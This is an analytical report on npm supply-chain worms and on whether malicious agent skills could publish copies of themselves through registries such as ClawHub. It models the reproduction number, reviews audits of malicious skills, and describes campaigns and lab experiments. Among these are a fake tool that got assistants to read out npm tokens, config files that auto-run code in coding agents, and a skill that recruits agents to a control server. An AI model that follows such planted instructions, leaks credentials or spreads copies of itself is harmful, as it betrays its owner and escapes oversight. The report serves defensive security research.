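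On 8 October attackers infected a single version of the npm package for Tensorlake, a toolkit for AI developers, and the infected version stayed available for a few hours. *Shai-Hulud Worm Steals AI Credentials via Tensorlake npm* (Cross, 2026) dates the Shai-Hulud worm to August 2026, but the family was almost a year old by then. The Tensorlake version could publish infected copies of a victim's other packages, but Cross names no other package that it infected, so a program that can spread like a worm may not cause an outbreak.

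### Why the counts differ

Many reports confuse packages with versions. A package can have many infected versions, since the worm may infect it repeatedly. Pandya and colleagues report 526 packages for September 2025, but their list has a separate entry for each version, including 17 for one package. Krebs on Security's figure of 187 is a count of packages. Semgrep wrote in a headline that the TanStack wave spread to more than 400 packages, but its timeline lists 172 packages and 403 versions.

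For ChainDrop, Likhith counted 2,212 versions of 444 packages, Integrity360 counted 2,251 versions of 452 packages and Sonatype counted 2,225 versions. These counts differ by less than 2% and could be of the same list at different times. TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* quotes the security company Aikido's count of 1,381 versions of 868 packages, though the headline calls the versions packages. Aikido's list has nearly twice as many packages as the others but far fewer versions. Timing cannot explain that, because a later list would have more of both. The companies must have disagreed about which packages or versions to include.

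Counts of GitHub repositories are larger still. Many versions of the worm created public repositories to hold stolen data, and CyberScoop's *Shai-Hulud worm returns stronger and more automated than ever before* reports more than 26,000 exposed repositories in under 24 hours in November 2025. These counts can overstate the number of victims, since the 453 such repositories that Unit 42 found after ChainDrop belonged to only five accounts. The first wave also made nearly 700 private repositories public, with "Migration" in their descriptions. At that point ramimac.me's *Shai-Hulud* (2025) had confirmed only 36 of the repositories that held stolen data.

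Download figures are the least useful measure of spread. The often repeated figure of 2 billion monthly downloads for ChainDrop is the normal traffic of the affected packages, including all their clean versions. It suggests how much harm a long-lived infected version could do, but does not measure how many machines the worm infected.

### What the counts can show about growth

The @antv wave shows how misleading these counts can be. All 639 infected versions came from one stolen account, so they amount to one generation at most. The count measures how many packages that account could publish, and it would have been the same if nobody had installed them. Treating the rise from one infected version to 639 in an hour as repeated doubling would give about 9.3 doublings, or one every six and a half minutes, which would make the worm several times as fast as Code Red.

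The TanStack wave looks more like an epidemic, since infected versions rose from 84 to 373 by the end of that day. If the day ended at midnight UTC, the number doubled roughly every two hours. The next day's count was only 8% higher. The worm also may not have caused the whole rise by itself. Of the 169 packages, 127 were from outside TanStack, and 57 of these belonged to the automation company UiPath. Unit 42 believes that the worm spread to UiPath by itself, while Semgrep believes that the attackers targeted UiPath separately, and probably the AI company Mistral too. If Semgrep is right, the worm infected fewer than 70 of the 169 packages without the attackers' help.

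Counting publishers is a better way to measure a worm's spread than counting packages, because each new publisher requires a new credential. In the ChainDrop timeline, the worm reached eight namespaces by 10:39 and at most six more in the following two hours and forty minutes. The number of infected packages still more than doubled over the same period, from 205 to 433, mainly because one of the new victims had 141 packages. The outbreak had begun to slow, although the package count made it appear to be accelerating. npm's removals, which started at 10:39, probably contributed to the slowdown.

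#### The reproduction number

Even a perfect count of victims would not be enough to find R. In an outbreak that has ended, every infected host except the first ones caught the worm from one other host. If s hosts started the outbreak and N caught the worm in total, then the average number of hosts that each one infected is

(N − s)/N

This is always below 1, even for a worm that spread explosively until someone stopped it. Suppose that each of ChainDrop's 14 namespaces counts as one host and that the original maintainer is the only starting point. N is then 15 and the average is 14/15, or 0.93. At least two very different outbreaks would give this result:

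- The original packages infected all 14 publishers directly, and none of them infected another. R was 14 in the first generation and zero after that.
- The original maintainer's packages infected two publishers, these infected four, and these infected eight before npm stopped the worm. R was 2 for three generations of about 75 minutes each.

The first worm had already stopped spreading when npm intervened, whereas the second would have infected 16 more publishers in the next 75 minutes. To tell them apart, researchers need to know which package infected each host. Wiz's analysis of the November wave comes closest to providing this, since it identified the infecting package on many machines. It found that two packages caused over 60% of infections, which suggests that a few publishers infect many hosts and most infect none. ramimac.me found the same pattern in September, when nearly all the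 confirmed victims had installed one of two packages or something that depended on them.

The worms infected some publishers without the attackers' help, so R was above zero. But no wave kept growing for more than a few days, and the attackers repeatedly started new ones, which suggests that R fell below 1 once registries and maintainers responded. Nobody has shown that R was above 1 before then, though ChainDrop's spread to eight namespaces in about an hour makes it plausible.

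#### The generation time

The generation time is easier to estimate, at least for the fastest infections. If keyv infected the @thiennq publisher, that step took no more than three minutes and 13 seconds, but the attackers may have infected this publisher separately, with a credential they already had. The one-hour gaps between the AsyncAPI, PostHog and Postman infections in November are similarly ambiguous, because an attacker working through a list of targets would leave similar gaps. At the slow end, 29 hours passed between the SAP and Intercom infections.

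Each generation therefore plausibly takes from a few minutes to more than a day, depending mostly on when the next machine with a publishing credential installs an infected package. npm's first removals came about an hour after the infected keyv appeared, which is fast for an organisation that depends on outside reports. That would be fast enough against a worm that needs a day per generation, but a worm that needs ten minutes would already be in its sixth generation.

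### Worms that change the settings of coding agents

Several of these worms also wrote to the settings of AI coding agents. They used two methods, only one of which involved a language model.

Researchers found the SANDWORM_MODE worm in February 2026. It started from 19 npm packages that the attackers had published from two of their own accounts, and used stolen credentials to spread to other packages and GitHub repositories. Antipov (2026) explains in a Russian news report, *Заражает Claude, Cursor и VS Code через поддельный MCP-сервер*, that the worm also added a fake tool to AI assistants, including Claude Desktop and Cursor. The tool got the assistants to read out secrets such as npm tokens. The worm could therefore use an agent to obtain the credentials it needed to spread, although ordinary code did the publishing.

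CrowdStrike later tested how well security software could recognise SANDWORM_MODE. Nine of the 14 kinds of activity it studied gave a noticeable signal, but only two of its detection rules were accurate enough for customer alerts. Coding agents and build systems also run commands, edit files, use credentials and push code to repositories, so the worm's behaviour looked much like normal work. A self-publishing skill would be at least as hard to spot on an agent that regularly publishes skills for its owner.

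The Miasma worm did not need a language model to spread. In June 2026 it added files to GitHub repositories that made developers' tools run the worm automatically. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* describes such files for seven tools, including Claude Code, Gemini's command-line agent and Cursor, and the company counted 121 affected repositories. Some of the tools run the commands in these files as soon as a developer opens the project or starts an agent session. Most first ask whether the developer trusts the project, but SafeDep says that developers click through the question without reading it.

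The worms in the SAP and TanStack waves used this method before ChainDrop did. Datadog Security Labs' *'ChainDrop' worm compromises hundreds of popular npm packages* (2026) found that ChainDrop could write its files to up to 50 branches (parallel versions of the code) in a repository. Datadog and Likhith both say the worm can start from either Claude Code or the editor VS Code. But Unit 42 examined the files more closely and found that the Claude Code route does not work in the version it analysed, because the worm's main program is not where that route looks for it.

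Changing settings lets a worm spread without npm. It can infect a developer's computer when the developer downloads and opens an infected project, even if they don't install a package, and npm cannot remove the infected files because they are on GitHub. Developers also share skills through repositories, so a worm that can write a settings file to a repository could write a skill there too. None of these worms is known to have done so.

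## How a skill could publish itself, and what sets its reproduction number

The npm worms needed a credential, a package to poison and other machines to install it. A self-publishing skill would need equivalents of all three, plus a model that reads the skill and follows its instructions. Whether it spread would depend on five numbers, and researchers have good data on few of them.

### The cycle, stage by stage

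The cycle starts when an agent fetches the skill, usually because the agent or its owner was looking for something like it. ClawHub's search favours close matches with a skill's name. Popularity has only a small influence on the ranking, according to *CLI*, OpenClaw's guide to the registry's command-line program. *Under the Hood of SKILL.md* (2026) argues that a skill's text also affects whether registries show it and whether agents select it. A new listing can therefore find users, but many copies would fail at this stage because nobody searches for what they offer.

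The model must then judge the skill relevant, open it and follow its instructions, and it may refuse if it recognises them as harmful. Some agents also ask their owners before running a command. A skill's author can weaken this protection with the skill format's optional list of tools to approve in advance. *Beyond Maliciousness* notes that in at least one major agent, this list removes the confirmation prompts for those tools. Only 770 of the 6,061 listings with readable headers included such a list.

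Next, the agent needs a publishing credential. If the owner has logged in to ClawHub on the same machine, a token is already stored there. If not, the agent cannot easily get one, because the normal login shows a code that someone must type into a web page and approve. The spread probably stops most often at this step, since most people who install skills have no reason to publish any.

A worm can sometimes use another victim's credential instead. According to GitGuardian, when the November 2025 npm worm reached a machine without GitHub access, it could find and use a token stolen from an earlier victim. The worm used these tokens to upload stolen data, not to publish packages.

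An agent with a credential can upload a copy of the skill. OpenClaw's *Publishing* guide explains that ClawHub first checks whether the token allows publishing for the chosen owner. It then runs automated security checks, and nobody can find or install the release until it passes. ClawHub does not publish the release if the checks find malicious content, fail repeatedly or time out. Code repositories usually have no such waiting period.

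Finally, other agents have to find and fetch the copy, which must still contain whatever made the last agent publish it. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested a worm on OpenClaw that could spread through a skill, but did not test this whole cycle, because the attacker published the skill and infected agents only recommended it to others.

### Four routes for the copy

The copy can be an update to a skill that the victim already publishes, which is how the npm worms spread. The update can reach the skill's existing users, so this route works only if the skill has some. OpenClaw's command for updating all installed skills would fetch the update unless the owner has pinned the skill to a fixed version. By default, the command also doesn't overwrite skills whose files someone has edited.

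A worm can also publish a new entry under the victim's name. This requires only an account that can publish, even one with no skills yet. ClawHub's minimum account age offers little protection, because the victim's account may be years old. The worm could publish many such entries, but each would start without users and have to attract them through search.

An agent that can push to a code repository could add a copy of the skill there or in a fork, a separate copy of the whole repository. Many copies built up this way in a recent trojan campaign. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) reports that the company AIR Security found malicious skills in 487 public repositories in November. Of these, 413 were forks, and 20 were real developers' repositories to which someone had pushed the files with a stolen GitHub token. The original attacker's account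 had been deleted by then, but the copies remained.

The number of forks does not show how many agents installed the skill, because forks are easy to make and people often make them without looking at every file. According to OpenClaw's *Skill format*, ClawHub's web importer also does not accept forks, only original public repositories that belong to the signed-in user.

The remaining route is imitation, in which an agent bases a new skill on a malicious one and copies the harmful part. *EVOMAL* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this in a closed library of code tools. For each task, the agent saw the five tools that best matched it, wrote a new tool and saved it to the library, where it could serve as an example for later tasks. With some language models, the copying continued after the researchers removed the malicious tools they had planted.

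In that experiment, every new tool went straight into the library. On ClawHub, an agent would also have to publish what it wrote. Some owners want this. One skill listed on ClawHub, clawhub-publish-flow, is meant partly for routinely publishing skills that an assistant has written. Its instructions are to publish only skills that have passed a local review, so a harmful copy would spread only if it passed that review.

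### The formula for R

Let q be the chance that an infected agent holds a usable publishing credential, and m the number of entries it poisons if it has one. An infected agent then poisons qm entries on average.

Suppose that each entry stays live for T days and that f new agents fetch it per day. It reaches fT agents in total. If a fetch leads to infection with probability e, one poisoned entry infects fTe agents on average. Multiplying the two steps gives the reproduction number:

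R = q × m × f × T × e

Here m includes everything the agent publishes while it is infected. If moderators delete a copy and the agent publishes another, that raises m.

The table works through two cases with invented but plausible values.

| Quantity | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| q, chance of a usable credential | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| m, entries poisoned per credential | 3 | 3 |
| f, new agents fetching each entry per day | 4 | 10 |
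| T, days each entry stays live | 1 | 1 |
| e, chance that a fetch leads to infection | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| qm, entries poisoned per infected agent | 0.06 | 0.6 |
| fTe, agents infected per entry | 2 | 5 |
| R | 0.12 | 3 |

In the low case, 20 of the 1,000 infected agents have a credential. These 20 poison 60 entries, which reach 240 new agents and infect 120 of them. The 120 then infect about 14 more, and the whole outbreak adds about 136 infections to the original 1,000.

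In the high case, 200 of the 1,000 infected agents have a credential and poison 600 entries, which reach 6,000 agents and infect 3,000. At this rate, the next two generations would be 9,000 and 27,000, bringing the total to 40,000 infected agents. That is roughly the number of active OpenClaw installations that Zhang and colleagues give for April 2026, so the worm would run short of new agents and slow down before reaching that total.

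The two values of R differ by a factor of 25, the product of a factor of 10 from q and a factor of 2.5 from f. The skill is no more harmful or persuasive in the high case than in the low one. Removal time matters just as much as the other factors. The low case would reach R = 1 if entries stayed live for just over eight days, and the high case would fall to 1 if they stayed live for eight hours.

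The formula multiplies typical values of q, m and f, so it underestimates R if the agents with credentials tend to belong to people whose skills are popular. For updates, f is also far from constant, because existing users may fetch a new version in a rush and few others may follow. R then depends on how many agents fetch the version before its removal, regardless of the daily rate.

Competition between copies has the opposite effect. Wu and colleagues similarly estimated R for their library by multiplying the chance that an agent copied a tool it had seen, the number of times a copy appeared in search results, and the share of new tools that stayed in the library. The result was above 1 for all six language models they tested, ranging from 1.3 to 7.3. But when they removed the planted tools, infections grew over five rounds with only two of the models.

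The researchers put the overestimate at roughly tenfold and attribute much of it to measuring each copy's reach on its own, whereas copies in the actual library competed for the five places in each set of search results. Part of the gap comes from how they measured growth, since the share of tasks that produce an infected tool cannot exceed 100%. But that limit cannot explain the gap for the models with which infections declined. Copies that competed for the same searches on ClawHub would likewise lower f as they raised m, so R might hardly change.

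### Agents and entries as two kinds of host

Malaria passes from a person to a mosquito and then to another person. A self-publishing skill similarly passes from an agent to a registry entry and then to another agent. Epidemiologists describe infections with several kinds of host by using a next-generation matrix. Each number in it is the average number of new infections of one kind that a single infected host causes over its whole infectious life, as *A Note on Species Richness and the Variance of Epidemic Severity* (2019) explains. For skills, the matrix is:

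| New infections | From one infected agent | From one poisoned entry |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 0 | fTe |
| Entries | qm | 0 |

The zeros mean that agents do not infect other agents directly, and entries do not poison other entries. One infected agent produces qm poisoned entries in the first step, and those entries produce qm × fTe infected agents in the second. This product is R.

The usual summary of such a matrix is its largest eigenvalue, which here is the average growth factor per step. It equals √R because a full cycle takes two steps. In the high case it is √3, or about 1.73. *Some Models for Epidemics of Vector-Transmitted Diseases* (2016) finds the same square root for mosquito-borne diseases and notes that R and √R give the same threshold, since √R is above 1 exactly when R is. R here always refers to the full cycle, from agent to agent, because that is easier to interpret.

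The matrix is more useful when a worm has several ways to spread. Suppose that infected agents also recommend the skill in messages, and that each one infects a other agents in this way. The zero in the top left becomes a, and the largest eigenvalue, λ, is the larger solution of

λ² − aλ − R = 0

This is above 1 whenever a + R is above 1. A skill with R = 0.6 from publishing and a = 0.5 from recommendations could keep spreading, although neither method would be enough alone. The R values of different publishing routes also add up, as long as the routes do not compete for the same agents. For example, a worm with an R of 0.6 from updates and 0.5 from new entries would have a combined R of 1.1.

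### Which factors researchers have measured

The least certain factor is q. No published survey appears to show how many agent users hold a publishing credential, so 0.02 and 0.2 are guesses. The closest data come from machines that the November 2025 npm worm infected. GitGuardian found more than ten secrets, such as passwords and keys, on 44% of them. But few of those secrets would let anyone publish a skill, and 59% of the machines were build servers, so the result is weak evidence about people who use OpenClaw to manage e-mail.

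GitGuardian's data on the secrets themselves are also hard to use. Of the 3,760 secrets that still worked when the company tested them, 1,071 were GitHub tokens. But the worm needed GitHub tokens to upload the data it stole, so these tokens were bound to be common in the files it uploaded.

ClawHub's operator could estimate q more accurately by comparing the number of working publishing tokens with the number of active agents. This would still miss coding agents that can push to repositories. There are many of these, so q could be well above 0.2 for worms that spread that way.

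*Beyond Maliciousness* provides some evidence on m. It found an average of 1.7 listings per publisher in its ClawHub sample. The real average is probably higher, because the sample covered only about 3% of the registry and would have missed most of a busy publisher's other listings. The number of existing listings limits m only if the worm spreads by updating them. If it publishes new ones, m could be much higher, up to whatever the registry allows.

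Download counts give a rough upper limit for f. Xiong and Zhang found a median of 515 downloads per listing in June 2026, or between five and six a day, since the median listing was about three months old. But f counts only new agents, and most downloads cannot come from them. ClawHub's 62.3 million downloads would average about 1,560 for each of the 40,000 OpenClaw installations, and 156 even if there were ten times as many installations. Repeat downloads, updates and automated crawlers probably account for much of the total, which makes f = 4 generous for a typical listing.

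Individual skills can reach far more agents. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports AIR Security's claim that its harmless fake test skill reached 26,000 agents. With the low-case values of q, m and e, R would reach 1 if an average of 33 new agents fetched each copy before its removal. One very successful skill is poor evidence about the average copy, but it shows that some listings can far exceed 33.

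For ordinary skills, T is so long that it hardly limits spread. Of the listings Xiong and Zhang saw in June, 97.5% were still there about three weeks later. For a malicious skill, T depends on how quickly someone notices it, and it can be zero if ClawHub's checks stop the release. The one-day value in both cases is an assumption.

Laboratory tests have measured only part of e. In *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems*, Qu, Deng and colleagues (2026) got past agents' defences in 11.6% to 33.5% of tests, but they assumed that the agent had already loaded the skill. On a real machine, e also depends on whether the agent ever has a task that leads it to load the skill.

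### What agents change compared with npm

Unattended build servers install only the npm packages that a project's files specify. An agent with the right permissions can search a registry in the middle of a task and choose a skill that its owner has never heard of. Publishing new entries is therefore a more promising way for a skill worm to spread than for an npm worm. Even when a person chooses the skill, the agent can install it and help with the setup. ClawHub provides a prompt for this that owners can paste into OpenClaw, although the prompt also tells the agent to ask before making broader changes.

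An npm worm is code, so it does much the same thing on every machine that can run it. A skill can spread through instructions alone, but infection is then less reliable, because the same instructions may work on one model and fail on another, or fail on the same model during a different task. But plain text does not depend on a particular operating system, and any agent that supports the skill format can read it.

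Agents can also reword a skill when they copy it, so defenders may not be able to search for identical copies, as they could with the first Shai-Hulud worm. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, a blocklist of every planted tool's name caught none of the 275 infected tools that agents wrote, because the agents had given them new names. But rewording can also harm the worm. In *AgentWorm*, a worm passed on as text tended to weaken from one agent to the next, mainly because the models copied it inaccurately. A bundled script avoids this problem if the agent copies the file unchanged, but then defenders can search for the script.

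Packages and skills can both update automatically, but updates take effect faster on an agent that is always running. A build server runs a poisoned package at its next build, whereas OpenClaw can start using a changed skill on its next turn. Automatic updates can also remove infections. Editors automatically installed AsyncAPI's clean replacement for its infected extension, and Wiz found that this removed most of the remaining infections. A skill's owner could likewise publish a clean version for agents that update automatically, but only after regaining control of the account, and the clean version would not undo other changes the worm had made to the machine.

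## Malicious skills found in public registries

Since the start of 2026, researchers have found thousands of malicious skills in public registries. Nearly all the known ones are trojans that attackers uploaded themselves. There is no confirmed case of an agent publishing copies of a skill it had installed. The closest cases to a worm are a skill with instructions for agents to recruit other agents, and a campaign in which attackers used a stolen token to plant more copies.

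### Audits of whole registries

One of the most careful audits covered SkillsMP and skills.rest, two directories that index skills on GitHub. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, collected 98,380 skills from them in January 2026. They counted a skill as malicious if it did something harmful, such as stealing credentials, running outside code or manipulating the agent, and if its design showed that this was deliberate. They narrowed the collection in three steps:

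1. They searched every skill for 14 suspicious patterns, with a language model helping to read the instructions. This left 4,287 candidates.
2. They ran each candidate in an isolated container for up to a minute, with fake credentials as bait, and recorded what it did. Of these, 762 did something suspicious.
3. Two researchers independently reviewed the 762 and agreed that 157 were malicious.

The 157 malicious skills made up 0.16% of the collection. One publisher was responsible for 85 of them, each imitating a different brand. The directories removed all 157 after the researchers reported them.

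The true number of malicious skills is probably higher. When Liu and colleagues rechecked a tenth of the candidates they had not confirmed, 1.9% were attacks the test had missed, which suggests about 80 such attacks among all the unconfirmed candidates. Another 93.2% had triggers that did not go off during the test. If every unconfirmed candidate with such a trigger were malicious, the total would be about 4,100, or 4% of the collection, but a harmless skill can also contain code that runs only under certain conditions.

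The audit was not well suited to finding self-publishing skills. None of its 14 patterns covers publishing, and a skill run in a container with only fake credentials could not have published anything. The audit might still have classed a self-publishing skill as malicious for collecting tokens, but the skill would have looked like any other that steals credentials. Liu and colleagues found one family of related skills under three publishers. A skill spreading from one publisher to the next could explain this, but so could one group using three accounts, and the researchers treat the family as an organised campaign.

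Two early audits looked at ClawHub when it was still small. *ClawHavoc* (2026), by the security company Koi, checked all 2,857 skills then listed and found 341 malicious ones. By 16 February, Koi had found 824 among more than 10,700. *ClawdPwned* assessed 2,556 OpenClaw skills against a standard list of ten security risks in language-model software and judged 49 "likely malicious". Not all of its examples are trojans, since one manipulates Reddit votes through multiple accounts, which is presumably what its user wants. It also reports one type of risk in 92.4% of malicious skills, but no whole number of skills out of 49 gives that figure.

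Other audits combined several registries. Snyk's *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* (2026) confirmed 76 malicious payloads in a sample of 3,984 skills. *MalSkills* (2026) describes a detector that flagged 620 of about 150,000 skills from seven registries, and manual review confirmed 400 of these. The largest count comes from the antivirus company ESET. According to Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026), ESET examined roughly 900,000 skills and considered about 25,000 suspicious and more than 3,000 malicious.

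| Audit | Skills examined | Judged malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |
| *MalSkills* | about 150,000 | 400 | 0.27% |
| ESET, in Expert Insights | about 900,000 | over 3,000 | 0.33% |
| Snyk | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% |
| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 | 49 | 1.9% |
| Koi, mid-February | over 10,700 | 824 | 7.7% |
| Koi, first audit | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |

The highest share of malicious skills is more than 70 times the lowest, and a single campaign explains much of the gap. ClawHavoc accounts for 335 of the 341 malicious skills in Koi's first audit. Excluding those leaves six among 2,522 skills, or 0.24%, which is close to the results of the three largest audits. The share therefore depends heavily on how many skills one attacker uploads. *MalSkillBench* (2026) comes to a similar conclusion from 703 malicious ClawHub skills, 607 of which relied on the same trick,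 a fake prerequisite that the user or agent had to install first.

Koi, Snyk and ESET all sell security products, so high counts are good for their business. But Koi published the name of every skill in its first count, so others can check it.

In *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026), VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, analysed 35,878 skills that others had submitted to it. People often submit files they already suspect, whereas a registry may submit every upload automatically. The share of malicious skills in this sample would therefore not be a good estimate for any one registry, but the sample is useful for studying how attackers hide instructions.

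All these audits count malicious listings, not infected agents.

### ClawHavoc

The ClawHavoc skills posed as tools that many people search for. Koi counted 111 posing as cryptocurrency tools, 57 as YouTube utilities, and 29 with names that misspelled "ClawHub". Most names on Koi's list consist of a common search term followed by a few random characters, so a single search could return dozens of near-identical skills.

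The near-identical malicious skills appear to have come from one source, although a self-publishing skill might also fill a registry with such copies. Koi found that all 335 used nearly the same method. Paubox's *Malicious crypto skills compromise OpenClaw AI assistant users* gives a slightly higher count of 386 malicious skills and reports that all used the same control server. The rise to 824 by mid-February doesn't suggest a worm either, because attackers who kept uploading could easily have produced it. The malicious share of the registry also fell, because honest publishers were adding skills even faster.

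Nobody has published a count of the agents or computers that ClawHavoc infected. The nearest figure is Paubox's report of almost 7,000 downloads of one publisher's skills. Many of those downloads may have done no harm, because the malware was in a separate program that the skill required. Someone had to install that program, and Trend Micro found that on a Mac the owner then had to type a password into a dialogue box. The download count would still include agents that never used the skill and owners who stopped at the password.

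The Mac malware stole browser passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and SSH keys, which people use to log in to servers and code repositories. The attackers could have used some of those keys to plant skills in victims' repositories. Koi describes no case of this, and the malware itself did not publish anything, so every known infection came from the attackers' own uploads.

### The copied skills on skills.sh

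In August 2026 Zenity Labs, the research team of a company that sells security for AI agents, reported a slower campaign on Vercel's skills.sh. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, the attackers cloned existing skills under similar names and kept the copies harmless until they had many installs. The attackers then added instructions that made agents collect credentials and send them to the attackers.

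Cloning a skill takes little effort. Liu and colleagues found a copy of a presentation skill that differed from the original only in three added lines, which made it upload the user's files.

One family of the skills that Zenity found had more than 1.7 million installs, almost half as many as the site's most popular skill. Zenity stressed that these were total installs, not unique users, and it could not say how many people the attack had affected. The total also includes installs from before the attackers added the malicious instructions. Agents that installed the harmless version and never updated it were not infected, nor were agents that updated the skill but never loaded it.

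The secrets the attackers targeted are more worrying than the install count. The skills looked for secrets including Git and package-manager tokens, some of which would have let their holder publish. A worm needs such credentials to spread, but these skills sent them to the attackers instead of using them to publish copies of themselves. Zenity also found hundreds of empty package names that the attackers had apparently reserved, so they could add listings without relying on their victims.

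Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills that Zenity had identified, but people who had installed them still had to delete them from their machines.

Some reports give even larger download figures, but these often cover much more than skills. Island's *AgentBaiting* (2026) describes an operation called FakeGit with over 14 million downloads from about 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories. Only a little over 800 of the repositories posed as skills or as MCP servers, which connect agents to outside services. Island, which sells security products to businesses, also found that those 800 or so repositories appeared more than 600 times in public registries and catalogues. Many such directories list whatever they find on GitHub, so a skill that could push copies of itself there might get listed without registry credentials.

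### AIR's test skill

In June 2026 the security company AIR tested how far a fake skill could get. It wrote a skill that offered to design a landing page for the user's brand, added it to a popular marketplace and advertised it on Instagram. According to Constantin, the skill was harmless and collected only the user's e-mail address. AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts.

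Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, compared AIR's account with the public record on GitHub and found both the request to add the skill to the marketplace and the review that followed. The skill was still available on 23 September, three months after AIR published its report. However, the number of agents comes only from AIR.

If the 26,000 figure counts agents that sent back an e-mail address, it is better evidence of reach than any of the download counts, because an agent must run the skill to send one. Some users might still have run it more than once or on several machines. If the figure counts installs, it has the same weaknesses as Zenity's 1.7 million.

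In either case, the skill did not reproduce. AIR still reached more than half as many agents as there were active OpenClaw installations in April, by Zhang and colleagues' estimate, so an attacker who can buy advertising may have little need for a worm.

AIR has a commercial interest in these figures. It sells a product that it compares to a firewall for AI agents, SiliconANGLE reports. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Air*, which announces the firm's investment in AIR, repeats the 26,000 figure. It adds that AIR later registered abandoned web addresses on which 925 skills still relied, and so "took control" of roughly 134,000 agents that had installed those skills. The 134,000 figure counts agents with one of the skills installed, many of which may never have loaded it while AIR held the addresses.

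### Skills that recruit other agents

The skill designed most like a worm is called wake-up. It invites agents to join a "collective consciousness" and tells them to recruit others. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) classifies it as a "semantic worm" because it tries to spread through instructions to language models. When a new agent registers with the skill's server, it can name the agent that referred it, and the server keeps a count of infections, the skill's own term.

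The skill also adds a file with instructions for OpenClaw to contact the server every four hours. The agent then uploads short pieces of text and checks for updates and new instructions. VirusTotal thought the skill was probably an art project or a social experiment, but considered the method dangerous. *ClawdPwned* also includes a wake-up skill from the same publisher among its 49 likely malicious skills, but it lists the skill because it puts outside content into the agent's memory, not because it tries to spread.

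Wake-up does not publish copies of itself, so it could spread only through recommendations. VirusTotal does not report how many agents had joined, or whether other agents had recruited any of them. The instruction to recruit shows what the author wanted, but an agent may ignore it or have no other agents to talk to.

The server's records could settle this. Because each registration can include a referrer, the records may show who infected whom, which was missing for ChainDrop and most of the other npm worms. A researcher with access could count how many others each agent that joined in the first week later referred. An average of two would mean that the skill was spreading fast, and an average of 0.1 would mean that nearly all its users had found it by themselves. The researcher could not tell these cases apart from the total number of "infections", which one person could inflate by registering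 many fake agents.

The ClawSwarm skills also recruit agents, but to an outside network. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) studied 82 skills that combined an innocent cover story with a hidden payload. Some similarly enrolled the agent with an outside control server, although the most common goals were stealing credentials and installing malware.

A recruitment skill that only enrols agents in a network is a trojan rather than a worm, because an agent that joins does not cause another to install the skill. But the network's operator can send new instructions to all its members, and could turn the skill into a worm by telling them to recommend or publish it. With wake-up's schedule, every active agent would receive such an instruction within about four hours. The outbreak would then start from thousands of agents instead of one, so it would be very unlikely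 to die out by chance.

VirusTotal describes another skill, devinism, that presents itself as the first AI religion and as a "benign memetic virus". Its installer adds reminders to the files that OpenClaw reads at the start of every session, so the agent may keep following the reminders after its owner deletes the skill. VirusTotal gives no evidence that devinism passed from one agent to another, but a skill that did spread could use the same method to keep spreading for longer.

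### TrojanPony

On 26 November 2026, AIR reported a campaign it named TrojanPony. Zahn explains in *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* that attackers had been publishing supposedly improved copies of popular skills for coding agents since July. The copies worked like the originals but also installed MopsStealer, a Windows trojan that can download a module for stealing credentials. One copy was still listed on skills.sh on 29 November.

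AIR found the attackers' files in 487 public repositories. OchtendKrant's *A counterfeit Claude Code skill behaves like the original* (2026), an AI-written digest of press reports, gives the most detailed breakdown.

| Type of repository | Number | How the files got there |
|---|---|---|
| Forks of the fake skills | 413 | Other accounts copied the attackers' repositories |
| Forks of a fake PC version of the game GTA VI | 50 | Bots copied the attackers' repository |
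| Real developers' projects | 20 | Attackers added the files with a stolen GitHub token |
| Fake AI apps | 3 | Attackers published them |

These add up to 486, and the missing one is probably the original repository for the fake game. About 85% of the total are forks of the fake skills, and these forks look the most like a worm's offspring. But nothing suggests that infected agents made them, and some of the accounts that did may not have belonged to real people. Five of the attackers' repositories had 2,482 stars between them, which AIR suspects the attackers bought. They could have bought forks too, as someone did for the fake game.

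Nobody knows how many people ran the malicious code. The trojan also spreads without skills. *Over 3,500 GitHub Repositories Distribute Mops Stealer Through Fake Software Downloads* (Baskin, 2026) maps a campaign about seven times as large. Baskin did this work for Socket, a security company that sells protection against such attacks.

The 20 hijacked projects are the strongest evidence of anything like reproduction. All of them belonged to one developer, according to ThreatRoundup, and the most prominent had 3,300 stars. For this one token, m, the number of entries poisoned per credential in the formula for R, was therefore 20, compared with the 3 assumed in the worked examples. The attackers also added an automated job that sends the projects' secrets to a Telegram chat. Those secrets could include credentials for publishing elsewhere.

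TrojanPony thus has most of the parts of a worm's cycle. It steals credentials, and the attackers have used a stolen credential to place their files in projects that other people trust. But no one has shown that the trojan or an infected agent placed those files by itself. The attackers seem to have done it, much as CanisterWorm's operator had to give the original version of that program stolen tokens. If they stop, TrojanPony will spread only through new downloads of existing copies.

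If the attackers stole the token from a computer that one of the fake skills had infected, then TrojanPony completed one generation with their help. If they got it another way, the 20 projects are only more starting points. For a second generation, the trojan would have to infect someone through one of those projects and steal their token, and the attackers would then have to use it to put their files in that person's repositories. AIR's count includes no other developer whose projects the attackers hijacked.

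## Experiments on self-replication among agents

Researchers have built several attacks that spread from agent to agent in the laboratory, but none that republishes itself in a public registry. Their experiments show that many language models will adopt an attack and pass it on. The experiments provide much less evidence about the reproduction number, R, because in most of them the researchers set how often agents would meet.

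### Early demonstrations

Two attacks from 2024 established the idea of self-replication among agents. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi's Morris II, named after the 1988 worm, spread among e-mail assistants that automatically stored incoming messages and consulted them when writing new ones. Lee and Tiwari's Prompt Infection spread through messages that connected language models sent directly to each other.

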